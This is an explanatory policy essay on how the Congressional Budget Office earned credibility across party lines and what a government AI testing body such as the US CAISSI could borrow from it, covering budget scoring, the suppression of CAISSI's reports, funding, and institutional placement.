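# How the Congressional Budget Office built nonpartisan credibility, and what a government AI testing body could copy

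## What the Congressional Budget Office does and why its numbers matter

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is an agency of the United States Congress. Its roughly 270 staff forecast the federal budget and the economy and estimate what proposed laws would cost the government. They make no policy recommendations. Congress created the office in 1974, and it opened in 1975. It has given lawmakers figures they did not want under majorities of both parties. People who design government bodies to test AI models have reason to study it, because those bodies will also have to report results that companies and officials would rather not see published.

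### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

Before 1974, Congress's only numbers on what the president's budget would do to the deficit came from the executive branch, whose forecasters understandably assumed that the president's economic policies would succeed, as Philip Joyce recalled in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (2021), his testimony to a House committee. Joyce, a professor of public policy, worked at the CBO in the early 1990s and wrote a book about it, so he is sympathetic to the agency.

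*Congressional Budget Office*, a wiki article reproduced on doc.surf, traces the office's origin to a fight between President Richard Nixon and a Democratic-controlled Congress that wanted to protect its power over spending.

The Congressional Budget Act of July 1974 (the Budget Act) gave Congress its own budget process. It required the House and Senate to agree each year on a budget resolution, a plan that sets totals for spending and revenue. It also created a Budget Committee in each chamber to run the process, and the CBO to supply both committees with figures. *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (Congressional Budget Office, 1990) described the aim as restoring a balance of budgetary power that many people felt had tipped too far towards the executive. The office started work on 24 February 1975, when Alice Rivlin became its first director.

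The president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), kept producing its own figures, so Washington now had two sets, which soon conflicted. Joyce cites the CBO's challenges, within its first decade, to Democratic President Jimmy Carter's energy policy and Republican President Ronald Reagan's fiscal projections.

### What the CBO produces

Most of the office's work starts from the baseline, a projection of the budget over the next ten years. Analysts use it as a benchmark, measuring a bill's effect as the difference from the baseline. The baseline generally assumes that current laws stay as Congress wrote them. If Congress has passed a tax cut that ends in 2029, the baseline shows revenue rising when it ends, even if every member expects an extension. This makes the baseline a poor guide to what will happen, and in an older edition of its introduction for lawmakers, the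 office warned readers not to take it as a prediction.

The baseline is built on an economic forecast. CBO's economists draw on government data, commercial forecasts and a panel of outside advisers to produce it, according to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). They then use the forecast to project revenue from each major source and spending for every account in the federal budget.

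Small differences in assumed economic growth change budget projections by large amounts. In the president's budget for fiscal year 2027, OMB assumed that the economy would grow by 3.0 percent a year after inflation, while the CBO expected slower growth. Jordan Haring, director of fiscal policy at the American Action Forum, a think tank, calculated in *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget* that the same budget would raise $7.8 trillion less over the years it covers under the CBO's assumptions. The figure is Haring's own. The CBO analysed the president's spending proposals that year but, as the American Action Forum noted, did not publish a full projection of deficits and debt under the plan.

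The CBO regularly re-estimates the president's budget, and its figures have long differed from the administration's. For fiscal years 1982 to 1990, its estimates of the deficit under the president's proposals were higher than the administration's in eight of nine years, by an average of $22 billion. The CBO's 1990 profile attributed almost half of that difference to economic assumptions.

The office also publishes a monthly review of federal spending and revenue, and outsiders quickly use its figures. Rainey (2026) reported in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* that the CBO estimated a $409 billion deficit for October 2026, $125 billion more than a year earlier. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, based its own statement on the same figure.

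Lawmakers care most about the CBO's cost estimate, or score, which is a published estimate of how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and the deficit, usually over five or ten years. The U.S. Code section *Analysis by Congressional Budget Office* requires the director to prepare one, as far as practicable, for every public bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate, and to give the basis for it. The section does not cover bills from the two Appropriations Committees, which set annual spending, but CBO analysts estimate those too.

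A conventional estimate accounts for how people would react to the bill. For example, farmers might plant different crops under a new farm policy, or more families might claim a benefit. But a conventional estimate holds the size of the economy fixed. Dynamic scoring also counts the budgetary effects of a larger or smaller economy. CBO analysts include dynamic results in the estimates Congress uses for enforcement only when Congress directs them to.

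The Congressional Budget Office is a small office, with funding of $74.75 million for 2026. Its director, Phillip Swagel, reported that figure in *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027* (Swagel, 2026) and asked for $76.3 million for 2027. The office had 274 staff on 13 March 2026, and he expected that number to fall to about 268 because spending on cybersecurity had left less money for the rest of the budget. In 2025 the office completed 779 cost estimates for authorizing bills, which create or change programmes, and 196 for appropriation bills. It also answered thousands of requests for technical assistance, mostly informal help to committees that were still drafting bills. In a companion statement from the same month, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) reported that its analysts had reviewed 2,809 amendments to a single defence bill.

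A CBO cost estimate can constrain a vote only if it is finished beforehand. In 2021 Joyce cited CBO figures showing that analysts had finished 75 percent of 291 formal estimates before the bill reached the floor. He left open whether the rest were late because the office was slow or because congressional leaders had refused to wait. By 2026 the CBO claimed that it finished estimates before floor consideration "in nearly all cases", but it gave no percentage.

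### One bill from committee to floor

A hypothetical example shows how a score can constrain a committee. Suppose members of a Senate committee want to pay rural clinics to stay open in the evenings. Congress has already adopted a budget resolution and divided the permitted spending among its committees. This committee can approve $20 billion in new spending over ten years.

The committee's staff first send a rough draft to the CBO. Analysts reply, in confidence, that a version open to every clinic in the country would cost about $34 billion. The staff then limit the draft to rural clinics, which by their own estimate should lower the cost to $18 billion, and the committee approves the new version.

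The CBO then publishes its formal estimate. Under current law, federal payments to clinics would total $100 billion over the decade, which is the baseline. Under the bill, they would total $126 billion. The score is the difference, $26 billion. The analysts explain that more clinics would sign up than the staff had assumed, and that the bill's definition of "rural" is loose enough to include some suburban clinics. The sponsors protest that they never meant to pay suburban clinics, but the estimate doesn't change, because CBO analysts score the text of a bill regardless of what its sponsors intended.

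The bill is now $6 billion over the committee's limit, which exposes it to a point of order, a formal objection that can stop a bill from proceeding for breaking a rule. A senator has to raise the objection, and an opponent of the bill will be glad to. The sponsors can ask the Senate to waive the rule, but a waiver takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes. (That requirement appears in the U.S. Code (2017) with an expiry date of September 2002, so its force since then depends on later renewals.) The sponsors have 52 votes, which is enough to pass the bill but not to waive the rule.

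So the sponsors revise the bill, without the CBO telling them what to cut. They tighten the definition of "rural", which saves $4 billion, and cut an older grant programme under the same committee, which saves another $2 billion. The CBO scores the new version at $20 billion, and the objection no longer applies.

President Barack Obama had said he would not sign a health bill that added to the deficit. Joyce argues that many provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that followed, took their final form because the drafters knew how the CBO would score them. They could know this because in December 2008, before the debate began, the office had published a guide to how it would treat the main elements of a reform.

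A rough comparison from the 1980s suggests that the influence of CBO's estimates depends on how budget rules use them, as well as on the quality of the analysis. From 1981, the law also required CBO to estimate what bills would cost state and local governments. The same office produced both the federal and the state and local estimates, often for the same bill. The office's 1990 profile acknowledged that the state and local figures had "little or no impact" on legislation. With few exceptions, members of Congress had ignored them in debate, probably because the figures placed no binding constraint on the budget. The federal estimates did affect outcomes, because Congress used them to judge whether committees had kept to the budget resolution. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act later attached a point of order to the reporting of costs imposed on states.

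### What the CBO does not decide

The CBO's estimates are advisory. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section, which sets up the office, lets the House and Senate Budget Committees determine all estimates used for points of order. In the clinic example, the $26 billion counts against the bill only because the Senate Budget Committee adopts the estimate, which it could also reject.

The committees have used that freedom. For many years they based their budget resolutions on the CBO's economic forecast, but in the late 1980s they switched to the administration's rosier one. The 1990 profile suggested two probable reasons: the CBO's gloomier assumptions made it harder to reach the fixed annual deficit targets set by a 1985 law, and OMB now had the last word on whether the government had met them. The law had at first given the CBO and OMB equal roles in that calculation and left the final decision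 to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's auditing agency. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that this decision belonged to the executive branch. Congress gave the job to OMB the next year and left the CBO to write advisory reports.

Taxes are the other large exception. For income, estate and gift, excise and payroll taxes, the CBO must by law use the estimates of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of both chambers whose specialist staff predate the CBO. If the clinic bill included a tax credit for doctors who work evenings, JCT staff would estimate the credit and CBO analysts would estimate the payments to clinics. For the 2022 budget legislation, JCT staff estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO analysts estimated the clean energy grants. CBO analysts typically estimate other revenue, including customs duties and fines. JCT estimators also rely on the CBO.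 The JCT's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* explains that they start from the CBO's ten-year projection of federal revenue.

A score also doesn't show whether a bill is worth its cost, because it counts federal dollars and gives little weight to benefits. Joyce points out, for example, that a policy that helps people live longer may look expensive because the government then pays for more years of their health care.

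### What credibility means

From here on, credibility means that people on opposite sides of a dispute use the same number, including the side it hurts. An AI testing body would have this credibility if companies based their arguments on its test results, even when those results hurt them or favored a competitor, instead of commissioning more favorable tests.

Lawmakers may accept a CBO estimate because a rule requires it, even if they don't trust it. The sponsors of the clinic bill backed down because they could not get 60 votes, and they may still believe their $18 billion figure. The Budget Committees provide better evidence of credibility because the law lets them use somebody else's estimate. Their leaders belong to a party, yet they sometimes choose to keep a CBO figure that sinks a colleague's bill. Joyce credits committee leaders of both parties with protecting the office from attempts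 to politicise it. In the late 1980s, however, the committees chose not to use CBO's forecasts. Credibility therefore comes in degrees, and an office can have it for one kind of number while losing it for another.

A cost estimate is one figure near the middle of a range, and Joyce sees "almost no chance" that it will prove exactly correct. Congress still needs a single figure, because it can't hold a bill to a $20 billion limit if the estimate is somewhere between $15 billion and $35 billion. Joyce adds that if the CBO published only ranges, supporters would quote the low end and opponents the high end, so the two sides would no longer work from the same number.

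The office also cannot rest its reputation on a full record of how accurate its past scores were. Congress never enacts most of the bills that analysts score. When it does enact one, the new money usually goes into an existing programme, where it is almost impossible to separate from the other spending. Joyce finds little evidence that the CBO systematically underestimates costs, but these obstacles limit how confident anyone can be in that finding.

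Formal independence does not explain the trust either. The CBO belongs to Congress, whose leaders appoint its director, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. The office has also often lacked popularity. The index in GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office* lists a January 2026 House resolution to remove Swagel, alongside CBO cost estimates for bills from the next two months.

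## Government AI testing bodies and the pressures on their findings

Two government offices come closest to doing for AI models what the CBO does for bills. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test what new models can do and what harm they could cause, but neither can make a company change or withhold a model.

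### What the two bodies do, and with what money

Leading developers let CAISSI's staff test models before release, mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The staff also evaluate foreign models and are supposed to coordinate federal agencies' work on AI risks. None of these duties rests on a statute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article that uses the office's earlier initials. Companies take part by voluntary agreement, and no official or developer has to act on the results. (In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the office into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).)

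The CBO has to score nearly every bill that a committee approves, but a developer can avoid a CAISI test by not offering the model. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on testing. It asks companies to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, but submission is still voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

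CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. It is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years, so Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million and estimated that UK AISI has almost six times as much. In November the Associated Press reported a ratio of eight to one, apparently because it left out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, a little more than the CBO's. The United States spends at most a fifth as much on CAISI as on the CBO.

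UK AISI also has more than three times CAISSI's staff. Transformer still described CAISSI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

Until June 2026, CAISSI published its own assessments of models' capabilities and how they compared with one another. Some of UK AISI's findings reach the public through the companies it tests. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models, which describe the models and their risks, each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISSI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British testers have been more adept. That may be right, but the count also depends on what the developers chose to include. If a testing body relied on these documents alone to publish its findings, developers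 would control which ones the public saw, just as a bill's sponsors would if CBO's estimates appeared only in their press releases.

### CAISSI from April to December 2026

CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in Trump's second term, and it became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026.

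In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as its head, but the White House forced him out four days later. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that The Hill attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

In May, CAISSI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order.

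In Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, those people also described a larger intervention. They said that the week after Trump signed the order, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Testing continued internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve the office's power.

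CAISSI had little private influence at the time to make up for the lost publicity. That summer the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. CAISSI's staff appear to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer concluded that CAISSI's evaluations had hardly affected the decision, which advisers and cabinet members with access to the president had made among themselves.

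Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his selection. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, and PYMNTS relayed a report that the post was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISSI while continuing to run NIST.

A Republican senator asked about the missing reports in June, although press accounts usually date Congress's questions to August. Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and his office announced the letter on 30 June in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd called for the office's research to be published "to the extent possible" and argued that publication helps American companies that build models and tests.

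On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to six officials, including three cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff. The senators were more concerned with these decisions than with CAISI's reports. MeriTalk reported that the White House had by then met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework but had not disclosed its contents. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

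Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick ten days after the senators did. Khanna (2026) raised the lack of a permanent head and the "recent cessation of publishing information on PRC AI models' propaganda and censorship". His complaint about publishing covered only propaganda and censorship, so CAISSI may still have been releasing other material on Chinese models after June.

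Khanna used the old name, and news reports were using the new one by 12 October, so the renaming probably happened between those dates. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounted that Trump had started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September. NIST's general page on the technology, which dates from 2017, has also been titled *Super intelligence* since an edit on 30 September.

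On 12 October CNA, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage CAISSI. If so, the White House had helped run the office since about April, the month Burns was removed.

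On 8 November the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told its reporter that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such a request falls short of a transfer, and the story did not establish whether the three officials had moved. It did establish that CAISSI still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the office.

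The closest thing to a resumption of publishing came from a company, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. On 28 October it announced a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISSI under a 2025 research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and that Scale had run about 30 leading models on the test. Scale also published the results, including the finding, awkward for developers, that models usually answered questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Outsiders therefore got a candid result from a project CAISSI had helped to build, but they could see only Scale's decision to publish it. A company that hopes for more government work is a poor substitute for a government body willing to publish results under its own name.

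Congress may soon apply more pressure. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs had promised oversight of AI companies. From January, those chairs could also demand CAISSI's unpublished assessments.

### Two readings of the move

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that they feared officials would alter or mute CAISSI's findings in deference to the technology industry. Trump had put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other leaders. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that these appointments present model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil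 rights.

Others expect CAISSI to gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. The summer's dispute over Anthropic's models supports this view, since CAISSI had test results that hardly anyone with power used. Britain's example also offers some support. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in Transformer's assessment the British body had more influence across government than CAISSI. UK AISI's findings still appear in companies' model documents.

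Both readings could be true. OMB, the president's budget office, has long had the standing that CAISSI's supporters want for CAISSI, and Congress still wanted its own numbers. A CAISSI run from the White House could become similarly influential and still produce numbers that the president's opponents would not accept.

The evidence so far supports part of the critics' case. White House officials stopped the reports in June, four months before anyone reported a plan to move staff, so the halt in publication doesn't depend on where the staff are based. But no account describes an official rewriting a result or ordering a softer one. That remains a fear, and outsiders can't check it while the assessments are unpublished.

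### Four ways to suppress a finding

Someone who wants to keep a test result from the public can replace the head of the testing body, cut its budget, withhold the models it needs, or block or delay its report. Different people control each of these.

| Way to suppress a finding | Who could use it | Evidence at CAISSI up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the head | The president and his staff; the commerce secretary | Documented removal, with no known link to a finding |
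| Cut the budget | Congress; the president, by requesting less; the Commerce Department, within limits that Congress sets | Feared |
| Withhold access to models | The companies tested | Feared |
| Block or delay the report | The White House; the Commerce Department | Documented since June |

The removal of Burns shows that the White House can dismiss CAISSI's head within days. He had hardly had time to produce a finding, and was reportedly dismissed because of his former employer. His removal may still affect findings, because any successor will know how quickly the job can end. Fall's resignation is much weaker evidence of pressure, since nobody has given a reason for it. But it left CAISSI with an acting director who also runs NIST and so has less time to defend one small unit's reports.

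No source reports a cut to CAISSI's budget, and some lawmakers want to increase it. But the loan supplies about a third of this year's money. When it runs out, the office will shrink unless someone replaces that money, even if nobody votes for a cut.

The Pentagon has already made large cuts to one of its own testing bodies, the independent office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which reviews whether new weapons work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025, and the office lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Hegseth said the purpose was to save money. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, found it suspicious that the cuts came before a proposal for a very large increase in military spending.

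Companies could withhold models from CAISSI without any government involvement, because their agreements with it are voluntary. There is no documented case of a developer doing so to hide a result, and OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISSI. But companies may act differently once testing conflicts with their interests. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that developers might change their release plans if they expected security officials to judge a model risky and delay it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also promote private evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. If such firms become the normal route, a developer could refuse CAISSI access and still say that outsiders had tested its model.

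The halt in CAISSI's reports is the clearest case of suppression, although it began as a delay. Officials tied it to carrying out the June order. The White House had finished the testing framework the order required by August, but the reports had still not resumed in November. A pause with no end date gives officials the same control as a ban without requiring them to defend one.

Some secrecy is reasonable for an AI testing body, so the CBO is an imperfect guide here. Nobody can do harm with an estimate of what rural clinics will cost, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help an attacker. That is a stronger reason to withhold a test's details than its result. Scale kept its chemistry questions private, partly so that developers could not train models on them, but still announced the models' scores.

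The Pentagon also cited security when its weapons-testing office took its reports off the public internet. An official said that adversaries could use AI tools to build a profile of American military weaknesses from them. Reading the collection now requires a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. The office is legally required to publish its annual reports online, and in August 2026 two members of Congress were still writing to Hegseth to ask for an explanation.

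## Where the body sits, who can order its work and who pays

The Pentagon could take its weapons-testing reports off the public internet because the office that writes them belongs to the Pentagon. It had no such control over a CBO report of 15 September 2026 on what the war with Iran had cost, because the CBO belongs to Congress. The designers of an AI testing body have to choose its branch of government early, since that choice largely decides who can withhold its reports, assign its work and set its budget.

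### Reports that no president approves

Federal law makes the CBO "an office of the Congress". Its director can publish without clearance from the White House or any department. According to the CBO's 1990 profile, the office works for both chambers, and for the majority and minority parties in each. By law, the two Budget Committees have first claim on its time. The committees that handle appropriations and taxes also have priority. Other committees get cost estimates and budget figures, and further analysis as time allows.

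In the 1980s, Senate committees sponsored 53 percent of the studies that the CBO published on request, and House committees sponsored 44 percent. The profile, which is the office's own account, says that serving both chambers pushed it towards nonpartisanship. The logic is sound, because a director who skewed a number to please one chamber's leaders would soon face complaints from the other chamber, or from the minority party in the same one.

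The Iran report shows what the minority party can get from the CBO. The war began on 28 February 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Five days later Boyle (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, wrote to the CBO's director asking for the cost of operations, the effect on consumer prices, and the cost of diverting forces from elsewhere, such as an aircraft carrier stationed near Taiwan. He wanted several scenarios analyzed, including one with American troops on the ground. In May a group of Senate Democrats, also in the minority, asked the CBO for the war's true cost (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Merkley, Schumer, Lawmakers Urge Nonpartisan Congressional Scorekeeper to Determine True Cost*, 2026).

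CBO analysts estimated that the Iran war had cost the Defense Department about $38 billion up to 1 August. CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* reported that $21.7 billion of this was for replacing munitions. The analysts also warned that the military would have fewer missile interceptors for several years, which could matter in a conflict over Taiwan. President Trump had claimed that the country had "virtually unlimited" higher-grade ammunition.

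The total itself was less awkward for the administration. The Straits Times' *Iran war has cost US military $48 billion* (2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars) noted that Defense Secretary Hegseth had given a figure of $37.5 billion in July. Boyle used the CBO's number to attack the war, but Hegseth's own figure made it hard for him to call that number inflated.

The answer took more than six months, though, and it was incomplete. Belonging to Congress let the CBO publish without the Defense Department's consent, but it didn't get the department to respond to the CBO's requests for information. Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the passage in which the CBO declined to estimate the damage to American bases in the Middle East, partly because the department had not supplied the value of what was destroyed.

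Even so, Boyle did better than the five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August about access to AI models. He could order an analysis from an office that works for him, while the senators could only ask officials to explain decisions they had already made. If a testing body accepted requests from the minority, opposition members could ask it to examine a model that the president's allies had praised. It would also need something like the CBO's order of priority, because a body with CAISI's budget could not run a serious test for every member who wanted one.

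### Richard Foster's estimates

Things can go differently for an analyst inside a department. In 2003, Congress was debating whether to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Lawmakers of both parties regularly asked Richard Foster, chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, what parts of the bill would cost.

Foster was a career civil servant with unusually strong protection on paper. A 1997 law required him to follow professional standards of actuarial independence and allowed his removal only for cause. The lawmakers who negotiated the law called his office's independence in helping Congress "vital".

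The fullest official account is *Department of Health and Human Services Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004), a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It relies on facts established by the health department's inspector general. In May 2003 Foster gave figures on enrolment in private insurance plans to the majority staff director of the House Ways and Means Committee. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency, rebuked him for it. On 4 June, Scully's assistant told Foster not to answer the committee's requests and warned that the consequences of insubordination were "extremely severe". Scully also warned a senior Democratic aide that he would dismiss Foster "so fast his head would spin" if certain figures reached Congress.

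As a result, the committee's Democratic staff did not get the total cost of the legislation, or the analysis they had requested of its provisions on competition between private plans and traditional Medicare. Senators Mark Dayton and Edward Kennedy did not get the estimates they had requested of the premiums that patients would pay. Scully did not object to Foster's methods and let him continue the calculations. Foster also sent OMB, the president's budget office, similar analyses that Congress could not see.

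The CBO had scored the bill at $395 billion over ten years. The total mattered because, according to a newspaper report relayed by California Healthline's *CMS Actuary Told To Withhold From Lawmakers Cost Estimates*, 13 conservative House Republicans had said they would vote against anything above $400 billion. After the bill became law, the administration announced an estimate of $534 billion. That figure was for the finished law, so it is slightly wrong to call it the number Scully hid, as people often do. The requests Foster could not answer came in while Congress was still changing the bill. But the estimates he had were higher than the CBO's, and members voted without them.

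The higher estimates were not necessarily right. In a February 2004 letter, Holtz-Eakin (2004), then the CBO's director, defended the $395 billion estimate and traced the gap to particular assumptions. The administration expected 94 percent of Medicare enrollees to take up the drug benefit and 32 percent to join private Medicare plans, while the CBO expected 87 percent and 9 percent. Members could have questioned such assumptions in a hearing before the vote. Holtz-Eakin sent the comparison to the Republican chairmen of the committees concerned, with a copy to the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee. Nobody in the administration could have stopped him, whereas Foster needed Scully's permission to send a table.

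The inspector general's conclusions explain why Foster's legal protection failed. In *Statement of Dara Corrigan Acting Principal Deputy Inspector General*, Corrigan confirmed that the agency had withheld estimates and that Scully had threatened Foster, but found no crime. She also concluded that the actuary had no legal authority to give Congress information independently, because the agency's administrator had the final say over what Congress received. The 1997 law made Foster hard to dismiss but did not give him the right to publish, so the agency could withhold his estimates without Scully ever disciplining him. The Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Secrecy Is Called Unethical* reported Foster's testimony that he had not feared dismissal and had planned to resign in protest until his staff talked him out of it.

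GAO was tougher on Scully than the inspector general was. Every year since fiscal 1998, Congress had barred the government from paying the salary of any official who stops another employee from communicating with Congress. GAO's lawyers concluded that this ban applied to Scully and that the health department should recover his pay. The department refused, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Former Medicare Chief Should Repay Salary, Office Says*. By then, Scully had left for a law firm and an investment bank.

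### What Congress's own office may not do

An office inside Congress gets its freedom in exchange for a limit on its powers. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1986, in a case about the 1985 deficit law, which ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the government was going to miss an annual target. PastPaperHero's *Bowsher v. Synar, 478 U.S. 714 (1986)*, a summary for law students, describes how the cuts were decided. First, the directors of OMB and the CBO estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts for each programme. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, then reviewed their figures, applied his own judgement and reported to the president. The president had to order the cuts in that report, whether or not he agreed with them.

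The president appoints the Comptroller General, but under the law only Congress could remove him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution. Several members of Congress and a union of Treasury employees sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Bowsher v. Synar*.

The winning argument was that deciding which cuts a law requires, in a way that binds the president, is part of carrying out the law, which the Constitution assigns to the executive branch. Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out laws, because the officer would then have to please Congress while doing the executive's job. Since Congress had kept that power over the Comptroller General, it could not give him the final word on the cuts. Seven justices agreed with the result, and five of them supported the main opinion. Justice Stevens wrote a separate opinion, which Justice Marshall joined. U.S.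 Supreme Court records list Justices White and Blackmun as dissenting.

The rule applies even more clearly to the CBO, since either chamber can remove its director without the other. Its cost estimates raise no constitutional problem because they don't bind anyone outside Congress. When a senator raises a point of order based on a CBO score, the Senate is applying its own rules to one of its votes.

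Suppose Congress set up its own testing office and banned companies from releasing any model the office rated dangerous. The rating would determine what a company could legally do, much as the Comptroller General's report determined what the president had to cut. A court following *Bowsher* would very probably strike down that law. Congress could instead have the office publish the rating and leave the decision to the commerce secretary, who could ignore the rating but would have to do so publicly.

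Congress could also fix this by giving up its power to remove the office's head. That might allow the office to block releases, but it would weaken the tie to Congress that keeps the executive out of the CBO's work. GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), issued soon after the decision, urged careful thought before changing GAO's own relationship with Congress and the president.

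Losing the power to block releases would weaken a testing body less than it might seem. CAISI sits in the executive branch and cannot block a release either. A company also has less reason to fight a finding that embarrasses it than one that keeps its product off the market.

### The CBO's money

Congress funds the CBO through its annual legislative branch bill, which also covers, among other things, the House and Senate, the Capitol Police, the Library of Congress and GAO (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A president who wanted to cut off the CBO's funding would have to persuade Congress to do it or veto the bill that also funds Congress.

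Congress can limit the office's size directly, and it did so at the start. For fiscal year 1976 the new CBO asked for 259 posts, and the appropriations committees allowed 193, about a quarter fewer. The committees worried that CBO's analysts would duplicate the work of Congress's other support agencies. They also thought the plan put too many people on policy analysis, which was to have about 45 percent of the staff, compared with 20 percent for budget analysis. Demand for budget help turned out to be larger than expected, and by 1990 budget analysts were the biggest group, with 36 percent of the posts. By then the total had risen to 226, mostly because Congress had added duties and funded the staff to do them.

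The table of requests and appropriations in the 1990 profile suggests that Congress kept the CBO's budget slightly but consistently tight. In 13 of the 14 years from 1977 to 1990, Congress gave the CBO between 2 and 12 percent less than the office requested. After inflation, the 1989 appropriation of $18.4 million was worth about the same as the one for 1977. In 1986 the office also lost $726,000 to automatic cuts under the deficit law it was helping to apply. Swagel reported the latest appropriation, $74.75 million for 2026.

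None of this looks like punishment for particular findings, but Congress can do much more than tighten an agency's budget. In 1995 it ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it on science and technology. In 1989 OTA had received $17.9 million, almost the same as the CBO. In 2017 some House members tried to cut the CBO's staff. Putting an office in Congress protects its budget from the president, but the lawmakers affected by its estimates can still cut that budget.

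CAISI gets its money less directly, through the Commerce Department. Roll Call reported that Congress gave it "up to" $10 million for 2026. That wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so the department could spend less on the office without breaking the terms.

### The bill to put CAISSI into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the office a basis in statute. The bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and had support from both parties. It would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. An authorization only permits spending, so the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year.

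Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the centre would have too many duties for the smaller amount. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the question to hold up the bill, and promised to settle it later. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal basis with limits on state AI laws. The broader draft could lose votes from members who like the centre but want states to keep their own rules.

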